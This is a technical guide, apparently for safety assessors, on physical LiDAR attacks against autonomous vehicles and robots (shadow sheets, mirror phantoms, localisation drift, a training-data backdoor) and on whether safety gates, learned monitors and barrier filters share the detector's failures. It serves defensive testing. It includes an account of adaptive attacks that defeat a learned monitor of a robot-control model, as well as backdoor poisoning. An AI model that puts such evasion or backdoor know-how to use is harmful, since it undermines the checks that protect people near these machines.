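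The supplier can provide more useful evidence about this threat. The assessor should ask where the training data and any ready-made model came from, who could edit the labels, and whether the developer compared the files with the publisher's original copy. Searching the training data for clusters of points that look like a car but have no labelled box could find labels that an attacker deleted. It would also find honest mistakes, so somebody has to inspect the results. Placing a few bright plates and common stickers on a test vehicle is cheap and may expose a crude backdoor, but a pass is weak evidence that there is none.

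### Set up the trials and compare the results

As with shaped objects, each trial needs a control, here a matt board of the same size in the same place. For the sheet on the floor, the control is a matt sheet. If the robot stops for both sheets, the cause may be the sheet's edge rather than the missing returns. A mirror meant to create a phantom needs a second control that covers only the reflective side and leaves the stand and frame in view. For localisation, the robot should drive the same route several times without a mirror, because all three SLAM programs had some error even without one.

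The recording should include the point cloud, the occupancy grid, the detector's boxes, the estimated position and the command to the motors, all timestamped by the same clock. If only the final stop is logged, the assessor cannot tell whether it came from a phantom in the scan or a wrong position on the map. The assessor also needs an independent measure of the robot's true position, such as floor marks or a surveying instrument. Comparing two SLAM programs is not enough, because the same phantoms can cause errors in both.

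The next table compares the attacks. "Moving" refers to the vehicle or robot that carried the sensor.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Error caused | Sensor | Distance | Setting | Moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Hack, simulated | Route, sensor type, scores from a similar detector | Detector reports a car on an empty road | OS1-64 | 11–21 m in the first street | AWSIM driving simulator | Simulated only |
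| Shadow Hack, physical | Same as above | Same as above | OS1-64 | 10 and 15 m | Sheet on a real road | No |
| Mirror phantom | Route and general knowledge of the sensor | Phantom in grid and detector; vehicle brakes | OS1-128 | Approach from about 20 m | Car park and campus road, Autoware | **Yes, 8 km/h** |
| Mirror that hides a cone | Same as above | Cone missing from point cloud and grid | OS1-128 | Cone at 4 m | Car park, Autoware | No |
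| MirrorDrift, simulated | Route | Position wrong by 2.3–3.3 m | VLP-32c | Mirror within about 3 m of the route | Simulated mirror added to scans | Simulated only |
| MirrorDrift, physical | Route | Position wrong by 3.5–6.0 m | AT128 | Mirror beside the route | Outdoor course, mirror swung by hand | **Yes, electric wheelchair** |
| MOBA | Ability to alter training data | Car's box shrinks or disappears | LiDAR, alone or with a camera | "Close", "medium" and "far" | Outdoor recordings of a car with the plate | Not reported |

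## Check whether an attack on one model also fools the gate

Each of these attacks worked against a particular detector, map or localisation program. If a robot's gate uses a different model, or none at all, the published success rate is weak evidence of whether the attack would fool the gate.

An attack can defeat both a detector and a gate because they read the same corrupted returns, because they learned from data with the same flaw, or because they learned similar fragile features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. Machine-learning researchers call this transfer only when the shared weakness was learned, so the first case does not count. The assessor needs to know which cause applies because the remedies differ. Better training data can correct a detector that reports cars in empty spaces, but retraining cannot recover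 a return that a mirror deflected away from the sensor.

### The same corrupted returns

The mirror trials with Autoware are the clearest physical example. The phantom appeared in both the detector's output and the occupancy grid, which involves no learning. The detector and the grid both used returns with a wrong position, so an attacker would not have needed to know anything about either.

The same returns can also lead to different errors. Shadow Hack's sheet makes a detector report a car, while a rule that counts points in a stop zone finds none. Kobayashi and colleagues used this difference in BBValidator, which checks the same point cloud as the detector and rejects any reported box that contains too few points. With suitable settings, it removed the phantom car from all 111 scans in which their attack had succeeded. It would help less against a mirror phantom, which contains points.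 The smallest mirror in the Autoware trials produced up to 25 points, and one of BBValidator's successful settings required only eight.

If a gate uses a fixed rule instead of a learned model, the assessor can often use that rule and a recording of the corrupted LiDAR returns to predict whether an attack will fool the gate. The attack's success rate against the detector adds little to this prediction.

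### The empty cars in KITTI

Shadow Hack illustrates how a flaw in the training data can spread to several models. Kobayashi and colleagues found 28,242 labelled cars in KITTI, of which 332 (1.2 per cent) contain no LiDAR points and 2,820 (10 per cent) contain ten or fewer. Cheng and colleagues report 28,742 labelled cars, of which 25,844 contain more than ten points. The totals differ by exactly 500, which may be a misprint, but in both counts about 10 per cent of the cars contain ten or fewer points.

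The annotators used camera images alongside the point clouds and labelled cars even when other objects hid them. Training penalizes a detector for every labelled car it misses. If a car has no points, the detector can reduce that penalty only by using the surroundings, such as the gap in the ground returns. This is probably how it learns to report a car in an empty space.

The best evidence for this explanation is that PointPillars was much less vulnerable to the attack after training on a relabeled version of KITTI. Kobayashi and colleagues re-annotated KITTI under a rule similar to that of nuScenes, another driving dataset, which labels only objects that contain LiDAR points. The attack failed on models trained with nuScenes itself, but that is weaker evidence because the datasets also differ in sensors and streets.

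A tracker needs these labels to follow a car that briefly disappears behind a lorry, so developers can't just delete them. A gate has less use for them because it should act on obstacles the sensor can measure. Developers could keep the labels for the tracker and train the gate without them, but the study did not test this.

An assessor can check for the same flaw in any training set by counting the points in each labelled box and reporting the share with none and the share with ten or fewer. The assessor can also ask whether the main detector generated the gate's labels automatically. If it did, the gate may have learned the detector's mistakes, even if the two models have different designs and the developer recorded new scans for the gate.

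MOBA, the backdoor attack with the painted plate, deliberately creates this kind of flaw. Four detectors trained on data with altered labels learned the same trigger, so a gate trained on that data could learn it too.

### Shadow Hack across detectors, 2024 and 2025

*WIP*, a preliminary 2024 study by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, tested the shadow attack on two detectors in simulation. Across ten urban scenes, PointPillars detected a phantom car in an average of 58 per cent of scans, while PointRCNN detected none. The 2025 study found much higher rates for PointPillars and added a third detector, SECOND-IoU. All three detectors were trained on KITTI.

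| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Rectangle of fixed size | Optimised shape |
| Adjustment to the scene | New position and angle for each scene | Same shape in every scene |
| Basis of the optimisation | One scan per scene | Distances from 7 to 17 m |
| Scenes | One flat, ten urban | Five in a simulated Tokyo |
| PointPillars | 100% in the flat scene, 4–100% in the urban ones | Mostly above 90% at 12–19 m |
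| SECOND-IoU | Not tested | About 100% at 8–23 m |
| PointRCNN | 0% | 0% |

The attack's success rate averaged 58 per cent but varied widely between scenes. It succeeded in at least 88 per cent of scans in four of the ten urban scenes, but in only 4 per cent in two others. Because the sensor did not move, the 50 test scans of each scene should have differed little from the one used for optimisation, so the search had presumably found no position that worked reliably in those two scenes. Kobayashi and colleagues noted that the attack worked better in open surroundings.

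In 2025 they also optimised the shape, and did so over a range of distances. These changes probably explain much of the improvement, but the scenes changed too, and neither study varied one factor at a time.

The two results also measure different things, since the 2024 figure is an average over scenes, each with one chosen shadow position, while the 2025 rates apply only to the distances at which the attack works. On the first street in the 2025 study, the attack succeeded consistently at 11 of the 30 distances tested (37 per cent). An approaching vehicle also passes through the other distances, so "nearly 100 per cent" overstates the chance that any given scan contains the phantom.

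PointRCNN resisted the attack in both the 2024 and 2025 studies, although it had learned from the same empty cars. The attack therefore needs both a flaw in the training data and a detector whose design lets it learn from that flaw. The 2024 study attributes PointRCNN's resistance to the removal of ground points before detection. According to the 2025 study, the model builds its boxes from points it has classified as part of an object. Both explanations imply that PointRCNN has no points from which to build a box on an empty stretch of road. Training PointPillars on scans without ground points would test this idea, but neither study reports doing so.

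The attack carried over more easily to a different sensor. With a simulated Pandar 40P, the shape optimised for the OS1-64 achieved about 100 per cent success from 11 to 27 metres. Changing the robot's LiDAR may therefore protect a gate less than changing how its detector uses the ground.

### Why separate models learn similar fragile features

Even with correct returns and sound labels, two models can fail together. Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial image often fooled networks other than the one they had used to make it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker changes every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the model's score changes by

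ε Σ |wᵢ|

Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score moves by 1. In a second model with weights wᵢ′, the same alteration moves the score by

ε Σ wᵢ′ sign(wᵢ)

If the second model's weights also have size 0.1 and 80 per cent of the signs agree, its score moves by 0.6. If only half the signs agree, the changes cancel out. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so the attack often transfers. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

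Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a broader account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each training image slightly so that an existing model assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that wrong class. A new model trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class, even though people do not notice them. Because these patterns are useful, separate models can learn the same ones, and an attack that changes them can affect all of those models.

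*Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack* (2024) uses decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate classes in the space of possible inputs, to explain why an attack on one point cloud model may fool another. Two models that classify the same objects well should have similar boundaries, so an alteration that moves a point cloud across one may also move it across the other.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, looked for the shared features directly. They ranked the points of an object by their influence on several classifiers and marked the top 200. These points were in similar regions for different classifiers, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. They then added a term to the attack's loss that prioritised damaging these features. When they used PointNet, an early point-cloud classifier,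 to make the altered objects, this term raised the success rate on the classifier DGCNN from 0.2 to 37.5 per cent. The average success rate over all pairs of models in their main comparison was 53.1 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for an early attack.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, restrict the attack to a few directions that different models may share. An encoder turns each object into a list of 384 numbers, z, and the attack describes z as a mixture of five typical shapes from the object's class. It then alters those shapes:

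z′ = (D + UΓ)α

The columns of D are the typical shapes, and α gives their shares in the mixture. U contains three directions in which the shapes may change, and Γ sets the amounts. A decoder turns z′ back into a point cloud. This attack transferred from PointNet to DGCNN in 55.1 per cent of cases, compared with 1.4 per cent for the early attack. With neither the typical shapes nor the restricted directions, the rate was 27.4 per cent, and adding the typical shapes alone raised it to 52.3 per cent. This supports the idea that models share sensitivities tied to the structure of object classes, although some attacks transferred without either.

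These results are for classifiers that receive one isolated object of 1,024 points, whereas a gate must find objects in a whole scene. The attacks may also move each point independently, which a physical surface cannot do. The success rates can include mistakes the classifiers would make without an attack. When the objects came from real scans instead of computer models, the early attack's success rate against one classifier rose from 1.2 to 27.3 per cent. Pang and colleagues attribute such increases to the classifiers' poor performance on real scans, not to the attacks.

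In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised an image patch on two camera detectors and tested it on a third, SSD. In the digital test, SSD's average precision was 57 per cent with a plain grey patch and 32 per cent with the optimised one. They also printed the patch and photographed it in real scenes, but give only example images from those trials. The result supports the theory but is weak evidence about LiDAR gates.

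### Transfer between LiDAR detectors

Cheng and colleagues ran a more relevant test with shaped objects on car roofs. They optimised an object against one detector, then measured how much it reduced the average precision of other detectors. They used a plain sphere as the control.

| Detector tested | Plain sphere | Object made against PointRCNN | Object made against Voxel R-CNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
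| PointPillars | 26.3% | 57.3% | 23.8% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 26.7% | 9.8% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 15.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 16.0% | 29.8% |

The optimised shape of the object made against Voxel R-CNN worked only on that detector. On PointPillars, the object succeeded 23.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the sphere, and on SECOND and PointRCNN it had almost no advantage over the sphere. The object made against PointRCNN did transfer, and it harmed PointPillars more than it harmed PointRCNN.

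A failed transfer test with one source model is therefore weak evidence that a gate is safe. An assessor who had tried only the Voxel R-CNN object would have concluded that these detectors share no fragile features. Making objects against several detectors of different designs is a better test.

This study cannot fully separate the effect of similar features from that of flawed data, because all five detectors were trained on KITTI. Object size may also affect transfer. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxes as seen from above, objects that covered more area from that view transferred better, perhaps because they changed more returns. They also set every point's intensity to zero, so the results do not cover attacks that rely on a surface's brightness.

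The advantage of an optimised shape can disappear in new surroundings, even on the same detector. On scans from a simulated town, the ordinary sphere reduced SECOND's precision by 47.0 per cent, while the better of the two new optimised objects reduced it by 46.1 per cent. The results for PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN were similar.

### Which failures each gate can share

The next table applies the three reasons to the five kinds of gate. Its entries are based on how the gates work, not on measured failure rates.

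| Gate | Corrupted returns | Flawed training data | Similar fragile features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective field | Yes, if the surface also affects the safety scanner | No | No |
| Clearance check on an occupancy grid | Yes | No | No |
| Emergency braking with a detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety filter | Yes | Only with learned inputs or rules | Only with learned inputs or rules |
| Learned monitor | Yes, if it uses the point cloud | Yes | Yes |

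A protective field usually has its own scanner, often mounted at a different height from the main LiDAR, so a sheet on the floor may affect only the main LiDAR, while a tall mirror can affect both. The assessor should record the output of both sensors during the same approach and should not assume that they give independent evidence.

The certified arrangement shares few weaknesses with a detector, apart from those of its scanner. The same is true of a clearance check on a grid built directly from returns. But if the mapping software first uses a learned model to remove people or vehicles from the scan, the grid can contain that model's errors. A manual may use the word "grid" in either case, so the assessor has to trace the data from the sensor to the gate.

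Safety filters need the same attention. Nav2's monitor can count raw points, which rules out transfer in the machine-learning sense. A more elaborate filter may instead calculate its correction from the main detector's boxes, so it will miss any obstacle that the detector misses.

A gate that uses no learned model can still share a weakness with the detector through its settings. If an engineer chose the gate's point threshold from the same recordings that trained the detector, and those recordings contain few dark or thin obstacles, both may perform poorly on such obstacles. The remedy is to test with obstacles that were not used in training or tuning.

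### Learned monitors under attack

No published study appears to have tested a physical LiDAR patch against a separate safety classifier on a robot. The Autoware trials come close in that they recorded a detector and an occupancy grid together, but the grid is not a classifier. Most of the available tests of learned monitors under attack use text or camera images.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a robot-control model's action fits the plan the model writes out before acting. The monitor's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored 0.996 against a simple attack that swapped the objects named in the text, but 0.493 against a stealthy attack adapted to the monitor. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean cases, it caught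 6.7 per cent of the stealthy attacks. A stronger adaptive attack lowered the score to 0.259, so the monitor usually rated attacked cases as less suspicious than clean ones. For small adversarial changes to camera images, the score was between 0.55 and 0.69.

The monitor's near-perfect score on the simple attack therefore did not predict its performance against an attacker who knew about the monitor. The equivalent test for a LiDAR monitor would optimise a surface or object to fool both the detector and the monitor. If the supplier tested the monitor only on attacks against the detector, the monitor's detection rate is probably too optimistic.

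*VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compresses an image slightly and checks whether the classifier's output changes, since adversarial images tend to be sensitive to compression. A LiDAR version could drop or shift a few points and repeat the detection. It might catch a shaped object whose effect depends on a few exact points, but probably not a large mirror phantom, because most of the phantom's points would stay where they were.

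Many monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good results on this task can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. LiDAR attacks support this advice. Shadow Hack produces a gap much like the shadow of a real car, and the mirror in front of the traffic cone filled the scene with plausible road returns, so a monitor could fail to flag either scan. It could also flag a new warehouse where the detector is working perfectly.

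A monitor built for one attack can even help another. Shadow-Catcher, a check against laser spoofing, looks for objects that lack the shadow a solid body would cast. In their 2024 study, Kobayashi and colleagues argue from the method's design, rather than from a test, that it cannot detect Shadow Hack, whose phantom car comes with a shadow.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates the detector and its monitor as one system. The system loses safety points when the monitor misses a detector error, and unnecessary interventions reduce its availability. A robot's gate also needs to be evaluated together with its detector, because the gate's average accuracy matters less than whether it works when the detector fails.

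### Count the joint failures

An assessor can measure this by recording in every trial whether the detector misses the obstacle and whether the gate does. Suppose a robot approaches a real obstacle with a patch 100 times. The detector misses the obstacle 40 times, the gate misses it 30 times, and both miss it 25 times.

| | Gate fails | Gate works | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
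| Detector works | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be

100 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 12

With these totals, chance alone would typically move the count by about two in either direction. A count of 25 is far outside the expected range, so the failures are linked. The gate fails in 25 of the 40 trials in which the detector fails (62.5 per cent), but in only 5 of the other 60 (8.3 per cent). Multiplying the two failure rates in a safety case would give a missed obstacle in 12 per cent of approaches, less than half the actual 25 per cent.

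The link has the opposite effect on false stops, reducing their number. Suppose the same numbers describe phantoms, and the robot stops if either the detector or the gate reports one. It would stop 45 times (40 + 30 − 25), compared with 58 if the failures were independent. This is another reason to keep missed obstacles and false stops in separate tables.

A link does not prove transfer. Suppose half of the trials took place under difficult conditions, such as a long distance and a steep angle, and that the detector failed in 38 of these 50 trials and the gate in 28. In the 50 easy trials, each failed twice. Even if the failures were independent within each group, the expected number of joint failures would be

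(38 × 28)/50 + (2 × 2)/50 ≈ 21

Most of the excess over 12 would then come from conditions that are hard for both the detector and the gate. The danger is the same, because the robot still misses the obstacle in 25 trials, but the assessor should calculate the expected number separately for each condition before attributing the excess to similar fragile features. The assessor should also do the same count for the control runs, because the detector and the gate may fail together even without a patch.

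To find the cause, the assessor should start with the point clouds from the 25 joint failures. If the obstacle's returns are missing or in the wrong place, corrupted returns probably caused both systems to fail. The assessor can test this by replacing the corrupted returns with those from the matching control run, taken from the same position. If both systems then detect the obstacle, the corrupted returns caused the failure.

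If the gate is learned and the obstacle's returns were correct all along, the supplier can next check for a flaw in the training data by retraining a copy of the gate on corrected labels, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with PointPillars, and replaying the same scans. If the copy still fails, it is more likely that the gate relies on fragile features similar to those of the attacked model. Testing the gate with objects made to fool several other detectors can then show how easily an outsider could exploit those features.

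## Follow a false return to the robot's motion

A robot may still stop in time when its detector and gate fail on the same scan, because its LiDAR typically takes ten or more scans a second. A missed obstacle causes a collision only if it stays missing until the robot is too close to stop, and a phantom has to last long enough to trigger the gate before it causes a false stop. How long an error lasts and the robot's speed and brakes therefore matter as much as the attack's success rate per scan.

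### Braking and cruise control with false detections

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied how such errors affect braking in a simulated car. They altered the detector's output directly by deleting real obstacles, adding false ones, shifting distances or making detections flicker. Because they did not test a physical patch, their results show how a controller responds to a given error, not whether a surface can produce or sustain that error.

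The simulated car used a learned LiDAR detector and a simple tracker, which followed each object from frame to frame and estimated its speed. Two rule-based controllers acted on this information. The automatic emergency brake calculated the time to collision by dividing the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead by the closing speed, and braked hard when this time fell below 1.2 seconds. The adaptive cruise control kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front.

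The researchers first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each without errors, for 720 baseline runs. The car made an emergency stop in 6.1 per cent of these runs, always for a real hazard. It had no collisions in highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles. The paper does not give the collision count for the other two scenarios. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with errors.

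| Error | Result with the error | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle vanishes for over 0.4 s, highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs; minimum time to collision 0.7 s | No collisions; 1.9 s |
| Real obstacles vanish, stop-and-go traffic | Gap below 1 m in 34.6% of runs | 2.3% |
| Phantom ahead, highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | Not given for highway alone |
| Distance overestimated by 20%, highway | Braking 0.5 s late on average; time to collision below 1 s in 18.7% of runs | Not given |
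| Distance underestimated, stop-and-go traffic | Emergency braking 46.2% more frequent; average speed 8.1% lower | Not given |
| Detection switches on and off between frames | Braking oscillates in 52.4% of runs | No oscillation |

The collisions happened after the lead vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, so it braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 17 metres in that time, while a robot at 2 metres per second travels 1.2 metres. The same gap in detection can therefore cause a crash on a highway but be harmless in a corridor, if the robot has 1.2 metres to spare.

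Phantoms lasting less than 0.3 seconds caused 72.6 per cent of the false emergency stops on the highway. The danger came from traffic behind the car. In 38.7 per cent of the affected runs, the headway fell below 1.2 seconds immediately after the false braking.

The 0.5-second braking delay from the distance error is longer than a simple calculation predicts. If the controller overestimates only the distance, by 20 per cent, it calculates a time to collision of 1.2 seconds when the true value is 1.0. At a constant closing speed, that delays braking by 0.2 seconds, so the tracker or changes in speed must have contributed. At 20 metres, a 20 per cent error is 4 metres, which a mirror can easily cause but a dark matt surface cannot.

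Flickering detections increased the average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 2.7 times the baseline. The oscillation was most common when another vehicle cut in, occurring in 61.2 per cent of runs. The flickering phantom produced by a mirror in the Autoware trials is a plausible physical source of this error.

The paper's percentages are less reliable than these mechanisms. It gives a minimum time to collision of 1.6 seconds for all baseline runs, yet the emergency brake, which should act only below 1.2 seconds, triggered in 6.1 per cent of them. It also states that baseline deceleration never exceeded 6.0 metres per second squared, but reports that 4.8 per cent of baseline events exceeded 6.5. It doesn't name the simulator, the scan rate or the number of runs that included errors. There cannot have been 120 such runs per scenario, because no whole number of runs out of 120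 gives 27.3 per cent. An assessor can use the study to decide which errors to test, but its rates are too unreliable to use in a safety case.

### Three safeguards in the controller

Ganiuly and colleagues also tried three changes that need no access to the point cloud. The first, a persistence rule, allowed emergency braking only after the detector had reported an obstacle in three consecutive frames. It cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. If the sensor took 10 scans per second, three frames take about 0.3 seconds, so the rule should have blocked most of the short phantoms that caused 72.6 per cent of the false stops. The measured reduction is close to that 72.6 per cent.

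The second change limited how quickly the braking command could rise or fall. It lowered average jerk by 41.2 per cent and ended the oscillation in 78.5 per cent of the affected runs. The third change slowed the car whenever detections became unstable. It reduced highway collisions after a vehicle vanished from the detections from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent of runs, but made journeys 6.8 per cent longer. An attacker could exploit this, because any surface that makes detections flicker would slow the robot.

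With all three safeguards, collisions fell by 68.9 per cent and false emergency braking by 54.1 per cent. The persistence rule alone reduced false braking by more, and the paper does not explain why. It also does not report how much the persistence rule delayed braking for real obstacles, which is the main drawback of waiting for confirmation.

### The distance a robot needs to stop

That cost can be calculated for any robot. If the gate requires n consecutive scans at a rate of f scans per second, the stopping distance is

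D = v(n/f + t_r) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the controller and brakes take to respond, and a is the deceleration. The term n/f covers the worst case, in which the obstacle comes into range just after the beam has passed.

Three scans at 10 per second take 0.3 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.6 metres. It would travel 0.2 metres if the gate acted on a single scan, so the three-scan rule adds 0.4 metres. The next table assumes three scans at that rate, a response time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

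| Speed | Travel during three scans | Travel during the response | Braking distance | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.38 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 1.13 m | 1.88 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 3.00 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 0.60 m | 4.50 m | 6.00 m |

A small robot may not have that much detection range. SICK's S300 safety scanner has a protective field of at most 2.10 metres when set to detect objects 50 millimetres wide, and 3.00 metres at the 70-millimetre setting, according to ManualsHive's *Maximum protective field range*. SICK also adds at least 10 centimetres to the stopping distance, and more for reflection-related measurement errors, low ground clearance and worn brakes. At 2 metres per second, the robot in the table therefore needs at least 3.1 metres, more than either setting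 provides.

With only the 10-centimetre allowance, this robot could travel at up to 1.96 metres per second using the longer field and 1.56 using the shorter one. If the gate acted on a single scan, the limits would be 2.13 and 1.72. Confirmation therefore reduces the safe speed by about a tenth, so an operator who adds it without lowering the speed limit or extending the field reduces the safety margin.

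A faster scanner shortens this delay. SICK explains in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) that its safety scanners must by default detect an object on two consecutive revolutions, and that users can raise this number to avoid stops caused by dust or welding sparks. The S300's basic response time is 80 milliseconds. If that covers two revolutions, a third adds 40 milliseconds, or 8 centimetres at 2 metres per second. The assessor should record the confirmation time in seconds, because three scans can take very different amounts of time on different scanners.

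These distances also assume that the person ahead stands still. SICK assumes the same in its examples, reasoning that the person recognises the danger. The robot in the table takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second after the obstacle comes into range. Someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second would cover 2.5 metres in that time, so a patch that delays detection by just a few scans could matter even though the stopping distance appears to leave enough room.

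### Why waiting does not remove a mirror image

A persistence rule filters out errors that last for fewer scans than it requires, as random stray returns and brief detector errors often do. The image in a fixed mirror, however, lasts as long as the robot is in a position to receive it. Suppose the phantom appears along one metre of the route and the LiDAR scans 10 times per second. A robot moving at 2 metres per second records the phantom in about 5 scans, and one moving at 0.5 metres per second records it in about 20, so it satisfies a three-scan rule at both speeds.

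Requiring six scans would reject the phantom at 2 metres per second, but the robot would then travel more than a metre before responding to any real obstacle. In general, a robot that waits for a phantom to disappear has to drive the whole stretch of route where the phantom appears, which is rarely acceptable within the stopping distance.

Tracking the phantom's movement does not help much either. In the mirror formula, the phantom's position does not depend on the sensor's, so if the mirror and the reflected object stand still, the phantom does too, even while the robot moves. A tracker would report an ordinary stationary obstacle. The Autoware car braked for this kind of phantom. Software has to remove it from the point cloud by other means, as MirrorGuard attempted in its closed-loop drives.

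Persistence rules can also make it easier to hide a real obstacle, because an attacker only has to suppress enough detections to prevent three in a row. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with the response time and brakes assumed in the table, must decide to stop by the time it is about 1.4 metres from the obstacle. If it can detect the obstacle from 3 metres, it gets around 10 scans before then. Suppose a patch gives the detector a 50% chance of missing the obstacle in each scan, independently of the other scans.

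| Rule for stopping | Chance of failing to stop in 10 scans |
|---|---:|
| One detection | 0.1% |
| Three detections in any five consecutive scans | 18% |
| Three consecutive detections | 49% |

Real misses tend to cluster, so these figures will not hold exactly. But the differences are large enough that an assessor should test any persistence rule with both a phantom and a partly hidden obstacle. The car study reported only the rule's effect on phantoms. A gate can also slow the robot after one detection and stop it after three. The lower speed gives the sensor more scans before the decision to stop and shortens the braking distance.

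### The inequality in a safety filter

More elaborate safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from danger and limits how quickly that margin may shrink. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, give the standard condition:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

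The state x describes the situation, such as the robot's position relative to an obstacle. The function h(x) is the safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The sum of the first two terms is the rate at which the margin changes. L_f h(x) is the part that does not depend on the command u, and L_g h(x)u is the effect of the command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it, so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. From the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to what the robot's controller requested.

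As a simple example, suppose the robot drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. The margin is h = d − 0.5, and it shrinks at the robot's speed u. If α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes

u ≤ 0.5(d − 0.5)

The filter allows speeds of up to 2 metres per second at a distance of 4.5 metres, 1 metre per second at 2.5 metres, and zero at 0.5 metres. The factor 0.5 suits the brakes in the earlier example, because a robot that slows from 2 metres per second along this limit never has to decelerate at more than 1 metre per second squared.

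The software cannot access the true distance, so it uses the sensor's estimate d̂. Suppose a mirror stands 2.5 metres ahead, and its returns place the nearest surface at 6 metres. The filter then allows up to 2.75 metres per second, so it passes the controller's request for 2 metres per second unchanged, although the correct limit is 1. The inequality holds for the estimated distance, but the robot drives into the mirror. If an absorbing surface removes the obstacle from the data, the filter has no inequality to enforce for that obstacle.

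The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the obstacles and positions that the perception software reports. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. The guarantee also has limits unrelated to perception. Bao, Li and colleagues found in *Not an Accident* (2026) that safety filters on humanoid robots can fail even without sensor tampering.

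Phantoms cause the opposite error. In the example, a phantom at 2.5 metres would slow the robot to 1 metre per second on an empty floor. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) simulated a filter that estimates obstacles from uncertain measurements, and added false alarms at random positions. The barrier value then spiked more often and occasionally became negative, meaning the filter calculated an unsafe state. A steady mirror image would be a harder test than scattered false alarms, because repeated measurements would support the image.

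### Allowing for a known error

Engineers can make a barrier filter more cautious if they know how wrong the estimate can be. Rober and colleagues compare two existing approaches. One applies the inequality at the estimated state and subtracts a safety term, but tends to allow collisions as the error grows. The other requires a command that is safe for every state within the error bound. This can make the robot indecisive, because one possible obstacle position may require steering left and another steering right.

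Their own filter combines the two. It assumes the worst case for the part of the inequality that does not depend on the command, and uses the estimate for the rest. In the one-dimensional example, with a maximum distance error of e, this gives

u ≤ 0.5(d̂ − e − 0.5)

An error bound e of 30 centimetres modestly lowers the permitted speed at 2.5 metres, from 1 to 0.85 metres per second. To cover the mirror, e would have to be 3.5 metres. The robot could then never approach a surface that it measured as closer than 4 metres, so it could hardly work in a normal room. No finite value of e covers an obstacle that is missing from the data.

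A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which makes it less cautious and faster to compute but removes the formal guarantee. Rober and colleagues tested it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot crossed a field of obstacles despite errors in its estimated position that led to collision under a standard barrier filter. The errors came from ordinary drift in the robot's odometry, its running estimate of its own movement, though a swinging mirror can cause the same kind of error. The test is good evidence that the filter tolerates moderate position errors on a real robot, but it did not include false or missing returns.

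### Filters designed for attacked sensors

*Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest design to a LiDAR patch defence. The system keeps several estimates of the robot's position, each from different sensors. For each estimate, it uses a stored map to calculate the scan the LiDAR should record there, then compares this with the actual scan. If no estimate fits, it looks for a sector of the scan whose removal restores the match. It then discards that sector and any position sensors that still disagree with the LiDAR.

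The filter limits the probability of entering an unsafe area with a barrier certificate, a related function whose expected value may rise by at most c per step. Over T steps, the probability of staying safe is at least

1 − γ − cT

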